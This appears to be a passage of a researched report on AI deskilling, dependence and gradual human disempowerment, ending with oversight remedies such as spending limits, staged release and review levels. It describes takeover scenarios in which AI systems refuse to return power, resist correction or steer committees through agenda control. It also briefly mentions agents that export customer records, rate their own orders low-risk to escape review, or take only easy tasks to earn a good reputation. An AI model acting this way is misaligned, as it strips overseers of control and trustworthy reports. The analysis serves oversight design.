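Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, they lost a habit of attention more than a skill, and the habit should come back faster than a skill would.

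*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI is removed. In the Norwegian trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
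| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI on other days. But the AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have come to rely on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss.

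*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. There is therefore little evidence that experts quickly lose skills when they use AI, and some evidence that any loss is temporary. Nobody has yet followed doctors who used AI every day for ten years.

### Skills that never form

An experienced doctor who gets out of practice has a skill to recover, but a beginner who always works with AI may never develop one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

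In one study, programmers who used an AI assistant scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those who worked without it, a gap of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. They also weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI system's work. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group, and probably learned from fixing them.

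Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway. Still, a firm that wants its beginners to learn could ask them to use AI for explanations, which would add a few minutes to the task.

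That experiment used a chat assistant, and agents leave people with even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their code, and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Even students who accepted the agent's changes file by file understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

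The students then had to add features without the agent. The agent group started with better code but understood it less, so they did about as well as the chatbot group. The experiment lasted only a couple of hours, and remembering code is a stricter test than most programmers face at work.

Other studies suggest that whether AI harms learning depends heavily on who uses it and how. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that people who had used AI did worse without it afterwards and gave up more often. But *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found no loss among beginners who had learned with a code generator. A week later, they did slightly better than those who had learned without one, though not significantly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed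 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Users who showed signs of using AI instead of practising tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached elite contests.

### When firms train fewer beginners

People would still need jobs in which to learn even if AI were a perfect tutor. Beginners usually start with simple tasks, which are also the easiest to automate. A firm that gives those tasks to AI saves money immediately, but the shortage of experts appears years later. Anthropic, for example, has been hiring proportionally fewer junior technical staff.

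Imagine an engineering firm with 100 senior engineers. Four leave every year, and four juniors who have finished six years of training replace them. The firm now halves its junior hiring to two a year.

| Year | Senior engineers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | The firm halves junior hiring |
| 6 | 100 | The last full group of juniors finishes training |
| 10 | 92 | The firm notices the decline and restores hiring |
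| 16 | 80 | The number of senior engineers stops falling |

For six years, the cut in junior hiring seems to do no harm. When the firm responds, it loses another 12 engineers before the new juniors are ready. Restoring the old level of hiring only stops the decline, so getting back to 100 engineers would require extra juniors and enough seniors with time to train them.

A firm that lacks skilled engineers can hire them from its competitors, but a whole industry can't. Competitors may also hire beginners away as soon as they become useful, so each firm has a reason to let others do the training. Apprenticeships had this problem long before AI, but AI makes it worse by removing much of the useful work that beginners did in return for training.

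The shortage may matter less than it seems from these numbers. AI tutors might cut the training from six years to four, or better checking tools might let 80 engineers do the work of 100. The shortage would matter most where only expert judgement can verify the work, which is the case that worries Catalini and colleagues.

A decline in people's skills will also be hard to notice early. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly track how people use the skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people form new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning across the economy. The quality of people's work is also an unreliable measure of their skill. In an experiment where students programmed tic-tac-toe, beginners who used an AI agent handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled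 students.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

People who work out a problem for themselves often help others too. A programmer who fixes a rare bug might post the solution on a public forum, and a doctor who solves a difficult case might teach another doctor about the disease. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when AI gives people the answer directly.

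The model separates general knowledge, which is shared, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms. People need both to make a good decision, and each makes the other more useful. People who put effort into learning produce both kinds, but they benefit mainly from the knowledge about their own case. AI advice replaces this case-specific knowledge, so people have less reason to make the effort, and fewer of them add to general knowledge. General knowledge goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep renewing it.

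A much simpler version shows why there is a threshold. Put general knowledge and AI accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that people learn only if:

> general knowledge × (1 − AI accuracy) > 0.2

The 0.2 is the cost of learning. While people learn, the gap between general knowledge and 1 shrinks by 10% a year. When they stop, general knowledge itself falls by 10% a year.

If knowledge starts at 1 and AI accuracy is 0.7, the left side is 0.3, so people keep learning and no knowledge is lost. If accuracy rises to 0.85, the left side falls to 0.15, people stop learning, and knowledge drops to 0.48 after seven years.

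Making the AI less accurate again may not fix this. At an accuracy of 0.7, the left side is now 0.14, so people still don't learn, even though the same AI did no harm seven years earlier. Banning the AI completely would work, because it raises the left side to 0.48. After five years of renewed learning, knowledge would be high enough to allow AI with an accuracy of 0.7 again. But if the community waited 16 years before acting, knowledge would have fallen below 0.2, and even a ban wouldn't restart learning.

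The full model leads to a similar two-stage policy, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary. A temporary moratorium on agentic AI would let knowledge recover past the tipping point, and a permanent cap on accuracy would then keep it there. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off than either no AI or very accurate AI.

The collapse happens only if AI accuracy exceeds a threshold and people cut their effort sharply in response. In professions with mandatory training, knowledge would erode without disappearing. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, make collapse less likely and always leave people better off.

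Nobody has shown that the real economy meets these conditions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the paper that presents the model never estimates how sharply people reduce their effort, although the result depends on it. The model is therefore a warning about what could happen, and we can't use it to determine what level of accuracy is too high or how many years we have.

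The best real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. This fits the model, but programmers may be having the same discussions in private chats and company wikis. They may also be using the time they save to work on harder problems, which could add to general knowledge.

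The model's assumptions about who produces and passes on knowledge are also debatable. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that it has identical groups of people with no overlap between generations, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know. AI can also add to general knowledge, as Anthropic's agents did when they made progress on an open research problem. According to the MIT summary, this would make collapse less likely, but knowledge would still erode unless the effect were very strong.

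A cap on accuracy would be hard to defend on this evidence, because making medical advice less accurate would harm patients now to prevent a loss that might never happen. Pooling knowledge better is a safer first step, since it helps even if the model is wrong.

### Processes built around AI

Even a firm that keeps its experts may be unable to go back, because it has rebuilt the rest of its operations around AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the extreme form of this "irreversible entanglement". They expect essential infrastructure and markets to become so dependent on AI that removing it would risk their collapse. They compare this to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense damage.

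Hendrycks and colleagues give no data for their argument, but a simple calculation shows how the handover could become hard to reverse. Suppose a manufacturer takes four steps over several years.

| Step | Saving per year | Added cost of going back |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system approves orders, and most clerks leave | $300,000 | $400,000 to hire and train clerks |
| The firm retires its old ordering software | $100,000 | $600,000 to replace it |
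| Suppliers connect their systems to the AI system | $200,000 | $1,000,000 to set up other arrangements |
| The firm empties its warehouse because the system reorders every hour | $400,000 | $3,000,000 to rent space and rebuild the stock |
| **Total** | **$1,000,000** | **$5,000,000** |

The firm can raise at most $2.5 million in an emergency. After the third step, going back would cost $2 million, which it could still afford. After the fourth, going back would cost $5 million and bankrupt the firm.

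The fourth step can still be a good decision. If the firm is worth $20 million and has a 1% chance each year of having to go back, which would bankrupt it, it loses an average of $200,000 a year to that risk, while the step saves $400,000 a year. The step is worthwhile unless the chance is above about 2%. But few managers could tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and those who never ask what it would cost to go back won't notice that the fourth step differs from the other three.

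The calculation also leaves out other firms. If 1,000 manufacturers each take a separate 1% annual risk of failure, about ten will fail in a typical year, and their competitors can serve their customers. If they all rely on the same AI system, they could all need to go back to working without it in the same year, and there would be too few clerks and warehouses for all of them.

Dependence also weakens a firm's bargaining position. The AI provider could raise its fee by up to $1.5 million a year and leaving still wouldn't pay for itself within ten years, even if the manufacturer could borrow the money. The manufacturer can limit such increases if it can switch to another provider. This may be easier than replacing older software, because different models can follow the same written instructions. But switching doesn't bring back the clerks, and it helps little if the new model makes the same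 mistakes.

The comparison with a power grid is also more reassuring than Hendrycks and colleagues intend. People control the grid, as they do a city's sewers, because they can repair or replace one part at a time. The danger is greater when the parts depend on each other so closely that nobody can remove one without stopping the rest.

### What an outage can show

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed repairs by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million. The cancellations were partly due to its crew-tracking software, which couldn't keep up with the changes. Delta still had its planes and crews, but it couldn't match them up fast enough without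 working software.

The outage shows that correcting a mistake quickly may not be enough once it has caused thousands of other systems to fail. Other airlines recovered sooner, so dependence on the same kind of software can harm one firm far more than another. The fault was in ordinary software, so the outage isn't evidence about AI in particular.

An outage is also easier to handle than abandoning a system. Staff can improvise for a few days if they know the software is coming back. If the manufacturer stopped trusting its purchasing system, it would have to operate without one for months while it hired clerks and rebuilt its stock.

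### The lesson of earlier automation

People have lost many skills to machines and rarely missed them. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and few office workers can take shorthand. A calculator does a narrow task with almost perfect reliability, and anyone who doubts its answer can check it on another calculator. Modern societies would be much poorer if they had insisted on keeping every skill that a machine replaced.

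This is a good reason not to treat every lost skill as a loss of control. The manufacturer can manage without anyone who types orders quickly, but it needs someone who can tell a good supplier from a bad one to check whether the system is choosing well. The main difference between AI and a calculator is that AI can take over this kind of judgement too, while still making mistakes that only someone with good judgement would notice.

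Institutions can bring back a skill they have dropped. The US Naval Academy dropped its required course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the stars, in the late 1990s. It began teaching it again in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The method was in books, and other people still practised it. Reviving a skill that exists only in the heads of retired staff would be much harder.

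Keeping a fallback often costs much less than rebuilding one. Suppose the manufacturer paid $150,000 a year for a maintained copy of the old software, a small reserve of parts and two clerks who place some of the orders by hand. If this cut the cost of going back from $5 million to $2 million, the firm could afford to return in an emergency. Each year it would then face a 1% chance of paying $2 million instead of a 1% chance of losing $20 million. That saves an average of $180,000 a year, slightly more than the fallback costs.

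The margin is small, and a competitor without a fallback could charge less in any year without an emergency. Firms may therefore keep too few fallbacks, for the same reason the two bookkeeping firms dropped their reviewers. Rules could require all hospitals and banks to practice regularly without AI, which would put them in the same position.

### How long each loss would take to undo

No study has measured how long it takes to reverse a large handover to AI. The times below are rough estimates that assume someone is willing to pay for the reversal.

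| What is lost | Likely time to restore it | What could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' attention and recent practice | Weeks to months | The experts retire first |
| A firm's software and procedures | Months to a few years | Nobody recorded how the old process worked |
| Supply chains built around AI | Several years | Firms can't afford to change back, or won't do it alone |
| A generation of trained experts | Five to 15 years | Too few experts remain to teach |
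| Shared general knowledge | Years to decades | People no longer gain enough from learning to start again |

AI could shorten some of the time needed to reverse the handover. It can document an old process before the last clerk leaves, rewrite retired software and tutor new staff. But a firm that doesn't trust its AI systems would need people to check the documents and the software, and it may have to train those people first.

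## How loss of oversight could become loss of influence

A firm that can't take its purchasing back from an AI system has lost some control over its own business. But the firm still needs customers and staff, and people can still vote for stricter rules or buy from someone else. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that these sources of influence could weaken too, and people could lose them for good.

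### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for the hypothesis in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of a longer paper from January 2025. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
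3. As AI replaces people, institutions will need them less, and deliberate steering will also become less effective.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Economies, states and cultures influence each other, so a failure in one can spread to the rest.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, which could lead to extinction.

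The second claim rests largely on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government that wants revenue has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated, even if its leaders don't care about them.

| People as | Why institutions look after them | What could weaken the need |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Firms lose output when staff are ill, untrained or on strike | AI systems that do the work |
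| Taxpayers | A prosperous population pays more tax | Taxes on AI profits |
| Soldiers and police | Rulers need them to obey | Automated weapons and surveillance |
| Buyers | Firms have to make what people want | Automated firms that mostly sell to each other |

In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces held back, which an automated police force might not have done.

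In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit makes the stronger claim that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful. Countries that live off natural resources provide some evidence for this. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper's claim that most of these citizens live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on public jobs and services but give citizens little say in how they are governed.

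Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil and still is one. Most Norwegians work and pay tax, so Norway isn't a full test of the hypothesis. These cases suggest that rulers who don't need taxpayers can more easily avoid answering to them, but they don't show that an established democracy would collapse if it stopped needing its citizens' work.

The first claim is also open to dispute. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) objects that institutions may already serve people badly. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 study of 1,779 US policy issues between 1981 and 2002, which found that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If Americans had so little influence while the economy depended on their work, being needed may protect people less than Kulveit and colleagues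 think. But Gilens and Page also noted that ordinary people often get what they want because elites want it too. AI could reduce that overlap, since the owner of a fully automated factory would not need good local schools to supply workers.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer, but their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get what they need to live.

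By their figures, pay for work makes up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. These shares overlap because one measures income and the other spending. Most of the economy therefore runs on people's work and produces things people want.

Suppose AI makes an economy ten times larger, but workers' share of it falls.

| | Output | Labour's share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 |
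| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

In the relative case, workers earn two-thirds more than today, so they may see no reason to complain, but firms have much less reason to care what they want. In the absolute case, their pay falls by more than 80%, and automated firms can outbid them for land and energy. The table leaves out income from property, which greatly affects whether people would lose influence at all.

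### How the losses could reinforce each other

A government could use taxes and laws to protect people whose work has lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion against such measures. A government that relies on taxes from those companies has less reason to resist them.

Culture could change as well. Ideas have needed healthy, productive people to spread them, so those that stopped their followers from working or raising children have tended to die out. AI-generated culture wouldn't have this limit. Even Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a detailed critique of the argument, accepts this point. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to Davidson, was most worried that people would come to believe it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly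 as possible.

People could begin to lose influence before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that individuals will first compete with teams that combine people and AI. If the AI pulls a team's work away from human values but the team still outperforms people working alone, important work could change in character while people still hold the jobs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, and voters may demand new taxes. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause major political upheaval before the technology arrives. Such resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely. But people can lose a political fight, and they would be in a weaker position if they could no longer strike.

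### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure the loss. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision if its members agree. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who is in them.

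In a seven-seat committee that decides by majority, any four members form a minimal coalition, so there are 35 such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

The first AI member removes 20 of the 35 all-human coalitions, although people still hold six of the seven seats. With three AI members, people can decide alone only if all four of them agree. With four, people can no longer form a majority on their own, and the AI members can outvote them. People could still win if the AI members disagreed or voted as people told them to, so the table shows what people can do without AI support, not how often they win.

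Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which robots become legal persons and eventually outnumber human voters. In a more ordinary version, a company's hiring panel would count an AI system's recommendation as a vote.

A second route is human disenfranchisement, in which people lose their place in decisions. If a committee shrinks from seven people to three because software now does most of its work, four people lose their say, even though every remaining member is human. Two people can then form a majority, which used to take four.

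The third route, agenda control, doesn't require changing the seats. Suppose all seven members are people who have to decide what to do about an old bridge.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Repair the bridge | Build a new one | Run a ferry |
| Two | Build a new one | Run a ferry | Repair the bridge |
| Two | Run a ferry | Repair the bridge | Build a new one |

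An AI system studies the options and puts two of them to a vote. Repair would beat a new bridge 5–2, a ferry would beat repair 4–3, and a new bridge would beat a ferry 5–2. The system can therefore get any of the three results by choosing which pair to offer, without casting a vote, and counting seats would not detect any loss of human power.

People who draw up agendas can also leave out options. A committee can protect itself by letting any member add one, but that works only if somebody knows what is missing. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because people may never learn about the options an AI system left out. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision one system handles. A falling override rate is ambiguous,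 though, because the recommendations may simply have improved.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition can decide everything. Whether people have lost power depends on who is in that coalition, so the end state doesn't by itself show that they have. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury, while a committee of seven independent AI systems has 35. The model can help people track a loss of influence, but they can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

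### Ownership and votes

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that the income would then go to the humans who own capital, such as factories and data centres. AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

People might stay rich for a long time even if AI systems owned capital and invested it better. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital and earn 15% a year, while people earn 10% on the rest. If nobody spends any of it, the AI systems will need about 103 years to catch up, and by then people's capital will have grown about 19,000-fold. People would be disempowered only relative to AI systems, unless AI systems also drove up the price of things people need, such as land.

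Kulveit replies in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that ownership depends on power. A property right is often just an entry in a database run by a state or company, and it has value only while somebody is willing to enforce it. Several critics quoted in Zvi's *Dos Capital* also doubt that today's property rights would survive such a large change.

Davidson asks why confiscation would be a bigger problem than it is now, since states already enforce property rights. A commenter on Davidson's essay replies that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right. Confiscation would do far more damage to people with no other income, even if it became no more likely.

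Ownership also protects some people much better than others because, as Davidson acknowledges, only a small fraction of people own significant capital. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates the questions this depends on, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

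Some economists expect people to keep earning wages because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour of typing is an hour not spent on legal work. Kulveit points out that this argument depends on the lawyer's time being limited. An AI system can run another copy of itself, so if a copy can do a day's typing for 10 cents, nobody will pay a person more than that.

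People without wages or capital might still have votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Votes can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. Few pensioners have jobs, for example, yet most rich democracies spend a great deal on them. But workers support this spending partly because they expect to need pensions themselves, and no democracy has yet had to look after a population in which almost nobody works.

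People can also keep formal power but lose real influence. Kulveit gives the example of the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it.

One commenter objected that the loss of royal power was closer to a violent takeover followed by surrenders than to a gradual decline. Parliament's forces defeated Charles I and he was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. This history still fits the idea of implicit alignment in one respect, because Parliament could defy the king partly by raising money and soldiers without him. People with votes but no economic role would be in a position more like the king's than Parliament's.

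Hendrycks and colleagues similarly conclude that a government paying its citizens from AI profits can later stop, so people also need something they can withhold, as workers can now withhold their labour.

### Help from aligned AI

If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could use them to protect their own interests. Davidson argues that national leaders and the heads of AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. Only a few dozen people would need to agree on a response, and AI could help them negotiate. Davidson guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved.

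Kulveit mainly replies by asking whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may approve decisions they don't really make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals. They might, but officials who approve almost everything may be slow to notice that their approval no longer affects the decisions.

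Good advice also helps only people who follow it. One of Kulveit's co-authors points out that today's leaders regularly appoint bad advisers. Another imagines leaders knowingly accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI can do as it likes. Each deal would pressure other leaders to make one too, because those who refused would fall behind.

AI could also change what people want. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable systems to a five-year-old dealing with adults, who can usually change the child's preferences by explaining consequences or offering new experiences. Influence doesn't require wealth. Kulveit claims that people with very little money, posting anonymously from India and Pakistan, have affected Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that people will copy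 others who are visibly doing well. But media companies may make more money from content that is bad for their audience, as the owners of some social media feeds already do.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In that story, AI companies can make truthful systems but sell flattering ones because customers prefer them. The companies then use the flattering systems themselves and stop hearing warnings. A minority insists on truthful AI but controls too little wealth to change the outcome. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, though still unlikely, because companies would have strong reasons to keep truthful systems for their own use.

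Davidson also argues that partly aligned AI might not last. Disempowerment would take years, during which people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems help, alignment should keep improving. If they sabotage the work, the danger is the more familiar one of AI seeking power for itself. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most distinctive if AI stays partly aligned for a long time, which could happen if alignment gets harder as systems become more capable or if safer systems remain much less competitive. Neither side has strong evidence about how long partial alignment would last.

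Davidson also objects that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good for people, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. This is plausible for many decisions, but people may have trouble telling whether a system is well aligned, especially once they depend on it to explain its own decisions.

### Power in fewer hands

Much of the disagreement is about who would end up with power. Davidson thinks the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe could deprive most people of influence, but would leave owners, executives and officials in charge. This elite could let markets and politics run while everyone else became less useful, without needing to stage a coup.

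Economists and other writers have reached similar conclusions. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI would make existing powers more effective and entrenched, and give society less reason to care about people.

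Kulveit disputes the idea that a few dozen people control large states and companies, arguing that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. For example, shareholders who want higher profits may replace a chief executive who slows automation to protect staff. But shareholders are people too, which limits this argument. If they agreed that the company was about to escape their control, they could vote for something else.

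Concentration of power among people is therefore the better supported outcome. For most people it might feel much the same as losing power to machines, since they would have little influence in either case. But it would probably be easier to reverse, because rulers can disagree, change their minds or die.

### What permanence and extinction would require

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to get it back. Boudreaux gives three reasons why the second condition might hold: AI systems in control might refuse to return power, people might lack the skills to take over, and AI might be too costly to remove from institutions.

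The last two reasons could delay a recovery for a long time, but probably not forever, because people can retrain and rebuild. Only the first could easily make the loss of influence permanent, because it involves something that actively keeps people out, such as AI systems that resist correction or a small group of rulers using AI to prevent any challenge.

Davidson thinks a gradual process would also give people time to understand the problem and respond. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because people may try to respond through institutions that have already stopped depending on them.

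Extinction would require a further step beyond loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues say only that it could plausibly follow, since people need a lot of resources. But in a very rich world, those resources might be a tiny share of the total. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, giving everyone today's average income would take 1% of it at today's prices. For people to die out, everyone who controlled that much would have to refuse to help, or the price of food, land and energy would have to rise enormously.

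One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that powerful people might prefer to spend the money on something else, such as digital minds modelled on the best of humanity. Some might, but extinction would follow only if nearly all of them made a similar choice.

The full argument depends on six premises, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Premise | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Moderate | Oil states fit in part, but democracies also protect people who don't work |
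| AI can replace people in nearly all important roles | Moderate to strong, given time | AI is improving fast, but most firms still depend on people |
| Votes, property and AI advice won't make up for most people's lost usefulness | Moderate | Ownership is concentrated, and no democracy has faced this situation |
| Owners and leaders lose their influence too | Weak | They would have good advice and strong reasons to act |
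| Nobody can ever restore human influence | Weak | Most known losses are slow to reverse, but not permanent |
| People lose the resources they need to survive | Very weak | Keeping people alive could cost a tiny share of a much larger economy |

Kulveit warns economists that an analysis resting on ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, holds in only 0.6% of cases. The same arithmetic applies to gradual disempowerment. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the first five would all hold about 17% of the time, and all six about 12%. At 50% each, those figures would be about 3% and 1.6%. These chances are only illustrations, and they should probably be lower for the last three premises than for the first three. But most people could lose their influence to a small elite even if just the first three premises were true, and at 70% each,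 those three would all hold about a third of the time.

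## What could keep delegated systems correctable

Most remedies for the slow handover are ordinary management tools, each of which addresses a different failure. A firm can adopt them without deciding whether people could permanently lose their influence.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One bad decision does great damage | Limits on authority and spending | Interruptions when a good order exceeds the limit |
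| People notice a mistake too late | Reversible actions and staged release | Slower work |
| People can't check everything | Checks where errors are costly | Reviewers' time |
| The checker misses what the system missed | Independent verification | A second source of evidence |
| Supervisors approve without looking | Deliberate friction | Delay and irritation |
| Nobody can take the work back | Required practice and working fallbacks | Doing some work less efficiently |

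### Limits, undo and staged release

The manufacturer can instruct its purchasing agent never to spend more than $5,000 on an order, but a summary of the agent's record may omit the instruction. A limit in the firm's payment system is safer because it applies whatever the record contains. The firm also needs a limit on total spending. Without one, the agent could spend $1 million a day by placing 200 orders of $5,000 each, or get around the order limit by splitting a large order into several small ones.

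*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes matching an agent's permissions to the stakes. An agent could have standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. In higher-stakes settings such as a hospital, it would get access only for the length of one task, sometimes after a person approves. Permissions can also limit what the agent can do, for example by letting it read certain rows of a database but not change them. A cap on the size of exports could have stopped the agent that sent out 45,000 customer records, even if nobody was monitoring it.

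Limits that are too tight can fail because staff who approve exceptions all day stop reading them. Limits can also be loosened for bad reasons. Tomašev and colleagues would give more freedom to agents with a good reputation, but they note that an agent could earn one by accepting only easy tasks.

A firm can make many actions reversible by holding payments for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. A one-day hold helps only if someone can spot the mistake within the day. It hardly matters to someone buying bolts but would be unworkable for a stock trader. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a task fails, the system should automatically hand it to another agent if it is reversible, and otherwise stop or ask a person.

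Staged release limits how far a faulty update can spread. CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped there. This works well for faults that show up in minutes, but not for slow ones, such as a supplier's parts wearing out in three years.

### Setting a review level

Suppose the manufacturer's system gets 1% of orders wrong. A clerk can skim an order for $2 and catch half the mistakes, or check it fully for $15 and catch 90%. The expected cost per order is:

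> cost of the check + 1% × share of mistakes missed × loss from a wrong order

| Loss from a wrong order | No review | Skim | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | **$1.00** | $2.50 | $15.10 |
| $1,000 | $10.00 | **$7.00** | $16.00 |
| $50,000 | $500.00 | $252.00 | **$65.00** |

Skimming is worthwhile when a wrong order would cost more than $400, and a full check is worthwhile when the loss would exceed $3,250. If 900 of every 1,000 orders are in the first row, 90 in the second and 10 in the third, following this rule would cost $2,180, including $330 for review. Reviewing nothing would cost $6,800, and checking everything fully would cost $15,680.

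To decide which orders to review, the firm has to know beforehand how much harm each one could do. Price is a poor guide, since the wrong $3 bolt can stop a production line. The agent shouldn't classify its own orders, because it could escape review by rating them all low-risk. Checking a small random sample of the unreviewed orders would show whether they were classified correctly.

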